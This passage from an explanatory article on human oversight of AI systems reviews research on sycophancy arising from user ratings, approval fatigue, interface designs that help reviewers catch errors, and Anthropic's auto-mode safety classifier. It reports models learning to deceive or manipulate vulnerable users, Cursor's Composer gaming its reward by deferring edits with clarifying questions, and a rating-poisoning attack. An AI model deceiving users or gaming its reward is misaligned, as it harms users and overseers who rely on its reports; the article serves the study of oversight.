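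This kind of harm is hard to see in average results. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

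The researchers designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They did not run tests on real people, which they considered costly and ethically difficult. They argue that the result still matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers.

Later studies offer evidence on that assumption. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude and found that users tended to rate favourably the conversations that might weaken their own judgement or control. These ratings cover whole conversations, so they can't show whether the same users would have liked a better answer even more. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that a small model's honesty fell substantially once nearly 40% of simulated users gave biased feedback. That share is far higher than the 2% in the other experiment, but both results can be right. It may take many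 biased users to make a model less honest in general, but only a few for it to learn to treat those users differently.

Training on people's preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. Developers usually train a model to predict text, then to imitate sample answers, and then to produce answers that people prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models after each stage. Before the preference stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. In one model, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, from 82% to 94%, came after the preference stage, during training on problems with checkable answers.

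This makes it unlikely that a developer could eliminate sycophancy just by ignoring ratings. It doesn't settle what happened to GPT-4o, because the three models were small and their preference training used fixed datasets, while OpenAI had added ratings from ChatGPT's users to a mixture of rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence on the causes is observational. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues that may reconcile the findings. Roughly, preference training makes a model more agreeable if the agreeable answers it already gives earn a higher average reward than its other answers. Earlier training stages could therefore create the tendency, and ratings could strengthen it in some models and leave it unchanged in others.

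Cursor's engineers are more optimistic about learning from users. They can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and in a live comparison its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, while users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer learned to exploit another flaw in the reward, which never penalised it for leaving code unwritten. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

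Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time cheating in live use than in a simulation because real users are trying to get something done and notice when they can't. That is plausible for code, which often fails soon after somebody runs it. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

### Tired raters and dishonest ones

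Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approval fatigue could create its own feedback loop. A tired user approves an agent's plans quickly. If the developer treats approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These are harder to check carefully, so users approve even more hastily, and the developer trains the next version on those approvals.

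This is a hypothesis, and they offer no experiment that tests the whole loop. Evidence supports some of its steps. Testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and Composer exploited flaws in a reward based on users' responses. It remains to be shown that training an agent on real approvals makes its work harder to check.

Collecting more approvals would not necessarily help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a related argument about the paid raters who compare answers for AI developers. Random lapses cancel out over many ratings, but a shift that many raters share does not. For example, raters might prefer a careful plan to a slick one 60% of the time when alert and 40% of the time when tired. If tired raters supply 70% of the ratings, the careful plan wins only 46% of comparisons, and a million more ratings like these would only measure that 46% more precisely.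 This hypothesis is also untested, and the paper proposes an audit to check it.

Some users may also rate dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user's ratings could lead a model to give all users false facts, fake financial news or insecure code, with little effect on its general test scores. The experiments used small open models in a simulated training process, so it is uncertain how easily the attack would work against a commercial chatbot whose developer filters ratings.

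## Which design choices help people step in well?

Hasty approvals weaken oversight and produce poor training data, so developers have two reasons to help people review better. They can change what reviewers see beside the AI's output, when they see it, how much they judge at once and which decisions reach them. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly on paid online participants, while companies have adopted others with much less evidence.

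### Confidence scores

A confidence score is easy to display and should help people decide which answers to check most carefully. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had something to add. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. On the other two tasks, people with this help also did better than either people or the AI alone.

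The score itself may account for little of the benefit, because no group saw the AI's answer without a score for comparison. The researchers also corrected the review model's poorly calibrated scores beforehand and told workers after each question whether they had answered correctly. That feedback may help people learn when to trust an AI.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores brought users' trust into line with the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Users could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Similarly, if an insurer's well-calibrated software gives its decisions on 100 claims a score of 80%, the operator knows that about 20 are wrong but not which ones. Reviewing them all helps only if she then gets more than about 80 right. Scores are therefore more useful for choosing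 which claims to review than for deciding them.

Confident wording can be misleading. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that language models writing in English are less accurate when they sound certain.

### Highlighted passages

A single score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful, so some tools highlight individual words. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with 30 programmers, who had ten minutes to fix each piece of flawed code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on words Codex had given a low probability, and once with highlights on words that other programmers had usually changed.

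| | No highlights | Improbable words | Words others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

The difference in time between the two kinds of highlight is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain the differences in tests passed, and the time limit cut many attempts short.

A model may give a word a low probability because many others would also fit, even if the word is correct. A new variable could have any of a dozen good names, so each name is improbable and gets highlighted. The probability highlights also missed a real error, where Codex had used "end" as a command, which Python doesn't have. To find the more useful highlights, the researchers first had six other programmers repair each piece of code, then marked the words that at least four of them had changed. This isn't possible for code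 a model has just written, but a company could train a second model on its records of past edits to predict which words programmers will change.

A newer experiment found no gain in accuracy from any display of uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people who did not work in medicine to answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four of them. Participants could also follow links and search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw uncertainty shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and the differences could be due to chance.

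The displays did change how people behaved. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed, much as clinicians in the deferral experiment read a withheld prediction as a "no". People who saw a score for each step searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% without scores, and clicked fewer links. The researchers suggest that the steps were clear enough for people to judge the answer without leaving the page. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so these people were relying on the model's rating of its own work instead of an outside check.

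These results come from one model whose confidence was often too high, and other studies of such displays have had better results. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises a lab study in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance and another in which highlighting confidence helped users catch errors. It also cites an experiment in which word-level cues reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on the AI.

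### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations of an AI's answers do not necessarily help people catch its mistakes, though many developers hoped they would. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer got 88% right. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Replacing them with explanations written by a person did not significantly help.

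The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A person who suspects an error must still find the right answer.

Explanations did help in an experiment where wrong explanations were easy to spot. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for some participants it also drew its path on the maze. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path made people less likely to accept wrong exits in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in small and medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation,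 presumably because following them took about as much effort as solving the maze.

In a small follow-up, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The researchers interpret this as people weighing costs and benefits, which the insurer's operators can illustrate. Suppose 5% of the software's suggestions are wrong, an error costs €50 and an operator's time costs €36 an hour. A full check of a claim takes five minutes, so it costs €3 but prevents an average loss of only €2.50. An operator who accepts every suggestion is therefore behaving sensibly. If the software marks the invoice line that gives the treatment date, and the check then takes 30 seconds, it costs €0.30 and is worthwhile. A paragraph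 explaining the software's confidence in the date would not shorten the check.

This may also explain why links to sources look more promising than arguments. In an experiment cited in *PaperTrail*, explanations made users rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify made them rely less on wrong ones. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations were associated with better results only where people also learned whether they had been right.

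### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who see an AI's answer first tend to start from it, as Dietvorst's forecasters did. One remedy is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes the person think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. In one, workers decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Workers looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

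| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its answer immediately, and 48% of the time with a forcing step. But people without AI still did much better on those questions, and the forcing steps hardly changed overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people with a forcing step did somewhat worse on the questions the AI got right, at about 67% compared with 72%. The forcing steps therefore seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's suggestions in general, including the correct ones. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than missing a right one.

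The three versions did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds. A stricter measure counted how often people replaced the AI's wrong answers with the best option. On that measure, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly improved, from 2% to 11%.

The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do on questions the AI got wrong. They rated designs with forcing steps as more complex and liked them slightly less on average (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5), though the difference in liking could be chance. A company that picks the design users prefer may therefore let more errors through, a mistake similar to OpenAI's with ratings of GPT-4o.

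Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. It suits a doctor reading a scan or an operator judging a claim, who can form a view in a minute or two. It makes little sense for a coding agent's commands, because a programmer who had to work out each command first would hardly need the agent. For high-stakes moments in an agent's work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest the lighter step of asking the person a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before they approve.

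### Plans instead of single actions

Programmers can review an agent's work in larger units, such as a plan, instead of approving one action at a time. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single permission requests.

Even if users reject plans more often than individual permission requests, that doesn't establish that reviewing plans prevents more harm. Suppose a task involves one plan and 50 permission requests. If users refuse 3% of the requests independently of one another, they will refuse at least one request in 78% of tasks. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so not every rejection catches an error. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among permission requests, but it reports no similar test with dangerous steps in a plan.

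A good argument for having a person review an agent's plan is that it uses their attention efficiently. Reading a plan for two minutes takes as long as answering 60 prompts at two seconds each, and it happens before there is any work to undo. A person or an automated check still has to confirm that the agent follows the plan.

Another option is *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article about Anthropic's customers on the company's website, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 PM. It worked until 5 AM and left three sets of code changes to review in the morning. Batch review works for changes that wait in a separate copy of the code until a person accepts them. It comes too late once the agent has sent an email or deleted a database. Before such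 actions, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent stop for explicit verification and perhaps offer several options instead of a single one to accept or reject.

Batch review also moves work to whoever reviews the batch. Code reviews slowed at the companies that adopted coding agents, so an agent that finishes overnight may only lengthen a colleague's review queue.

### An automated check for routine approvals

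Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode as a middle path between asking about every command and asking about none. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action before it runs, looking for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Safe actions run without a prompt. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

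The user's own rules still apply first, so a user can forbid a command outright. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost any command, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. To do these things, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also checks facts that a user might not think to look up, such as whether code is being sent somewhere public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

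In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions.

In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused six that it allowed, so having a tester also review every command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. These commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier's block rate could be lower for harmful commands that look routine.

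Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company's safety systems flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for review, and a model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

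Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The comparison also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. In a made-up example, each mode produces 63 sessions with serious harm, but the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also trigger flags. The shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions or explain what triggers a flag.

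Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests, and it had an interest in the outcome, since agents that stop less often are more useful to its customers. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on the classifier, tested it on cases designed to get past it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

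The vendor's figures also leave out how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. The software company Gusto found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check works. The block rate can't show that, because it includes mistaken blocks.

False blocks matter less if the agent finds another way to do the task, and they can make it worthwhile to show blocked actions to a person. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 commands, it blocks 89 dangerous and about 500 safe ones, so about 15% of blocked commands are dangerous. A person who reviewed only the blocked commands would see a dangerous one about once in seven prompts instead of once in 1,000. People miss rare things more often than common ones, so they would probably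 review these prompts better. The other 11 dangerous commands would run without review.

Some customers already keep manual review for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Today he reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

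### Taking control and giving it back

Stepping in well also depends on how easily a person can take control and return it. Herrmann argues that an interface should show a selected part of the automated process, suggest possible interventions and make them easy to start, stop and undo. In one of his examples, a car is parking itself when its driver sees preschool children approaching. The driver pauses the manoeuvre, and the car resumes once the children have passed. Because the intervention ends by itself, the driver can't forget to switch the automation back on. Herrmann also wants the interface to show the driver whether the car can't detect an obstacle at all or just has a dirty camera. His design is a concept that has not been tested.

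Auto mode's return to manual approval is a harder case. Isolated false alarms would seldom trigger it. If the classifier independently blocked 0.5% of safe actions, three blocks in a row would happen by chance about once in eight million tries. Three in a row therefore suggest that the agent has a real problem or that the classifier misunderstands the whole task. The person who must then approve actions may not have looked at the session for hours, which is the situation Bainbridge described in 1983. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when auto mode stopped the agent, it explained that the work had drifted from the original request. Such an explanation gives the person somewhere to start, but one satisfied customer's account on the vendor's website is weak evidence that users generally get useful explanations.

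### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure how well people review by planting known errors among the real cases. Suppose an insurer plants 50 wrong decisions in an operator's queue and the operator catches 30, or 60%. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/50, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 14 points, so the operator's true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If a colleague catches 35 of 50, the difference between them could easily be chance. Halving the margin would take 200 planted errors.

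Pooling the results of ten operators who each see 50 planted errors gives 500 observations and shrinks the margin of error for the team's average to about 4 points. The insurer could then tell whether a new screen layout or a shorter shift helps, without ranking individuals on differences that may be due to chance.

The insurer should also count how often operators reject correct decisions, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because obvious mistakes would overstate how well operators catch errors. The insurer must also correct the planted errors before they affect customers.

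Planting errors to measure how many mistakes operators catch can also change how many they catch. If the software is wrong once in 200 cases and the insurer adds an error to one case in 50, operators now meet a mistake about once in 40. Because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, operators will probably catch more of the real errors too. That is a benefit, but the measured catch rate will then overstate how well they did before the planting started, and may stop being accurate if the planting ends.

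Review times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. Either could mean that the reviewer's attention is fading, but reviewers also get faster as they learn the job. A falling rate of disagreement is as ambiguous as a rising acceptance rate. These signs are better for deciding when to plant errors as a test than for judging a reviewer directly.

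Two of the paper's monitoring proposals are new, and nobody is known to have tested them. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, on the theory that a person who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other tracks whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, which might reveal the feedback loop between tired approvals and training. The paper's other measures draw on earlier research, but it includes no experiments, so the evidence that these measures help people supervise agents is mostly indirect.

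This measurement is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could collect the data to improve oversight and later use it to decide who keeps a job. Reviewers who know this will try to keep their numbers good. For example, someone judged on review time can leave a case open while doing something else, which raises the recorded time without improving the review.

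When a reviewer misses a planted error, it is safer to treat the miss as a sign that the working arrangement needs to change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that nobody review output if they would personally benefit from approving it.

### Withdrawing review in stages

A company can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a regulator lets an AI prescribe acne treatments, only from a short list of topical drugs, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

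Each stage gives the physician less power. Approval in advance can prevent a bad prescription, a review afterwards can only correct it, and reviewing only a sample will miss most individual mistakes. The short list of topical treatments makes this more acceptable because it limits the harm a mistake can do.

The number of prescriptions in each stage limits what error rates it can detect. If 1% of the AI's prescriptions were seriously wrong, the first 100 would include none about 37% of the time, so a first stage without serious errors would be weak evidence of safety. The chance of seeing none in 500 would be less than 1%. Even 500 prescriptions without a serious error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. These calculations assume that the physician notices every serious error, which is doubtful if the AI's choice is on the screen from the start.

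The weekly sample is meant to show whether the system gets worse after an update or starts handling a different kind of patient. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 5%, the chance of finding at least one error would be 64% in the first week and 95% within three weeks.

A schedule based only on the number of cases would reduce review even if the system did badly, so a sensible plan also sets an error rate that triggers a return to the previous stage. The regulator would need a comparison group to learn whether the staging itself makes patients safer.

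### The choices compared

| Choice | Evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | People with AI and scores beat either alone on three tasks, but the test did not isolate the scores | Poorly calibrated scores mislead |
| Highlighted passages | Marking likely errors saved time; no clear gain in accuracy | Shading uncertain words raised agreement with the AI, right or wrong |
| Explanations | Reduced acceptance of wrong answers in large mazes; added nothing to scores on reviews and logic questions | Can make wrong answers more persuasive |
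| Deciding first, asking or waiting | Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 64% to 48%; no overall gain in accuracy | Takes time; users found it more complex |
| Reviewing plans | Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single actions; no count of errors caught | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Automated check | Blocked 89% of planted commands, against 13.6% for people; the vendor ran or commissioned the tests | Nobody sees the dangerous actions it misses |
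| Planted errors | Measure directly how many errors reviewers catch | Need many cases; surveillance |
| Review times | Ambiguous warning sign | Surveillance; easy to manipulate |
| Staged withdrawal | A worked example only, with no measured results | Small early stages miss rare errors |
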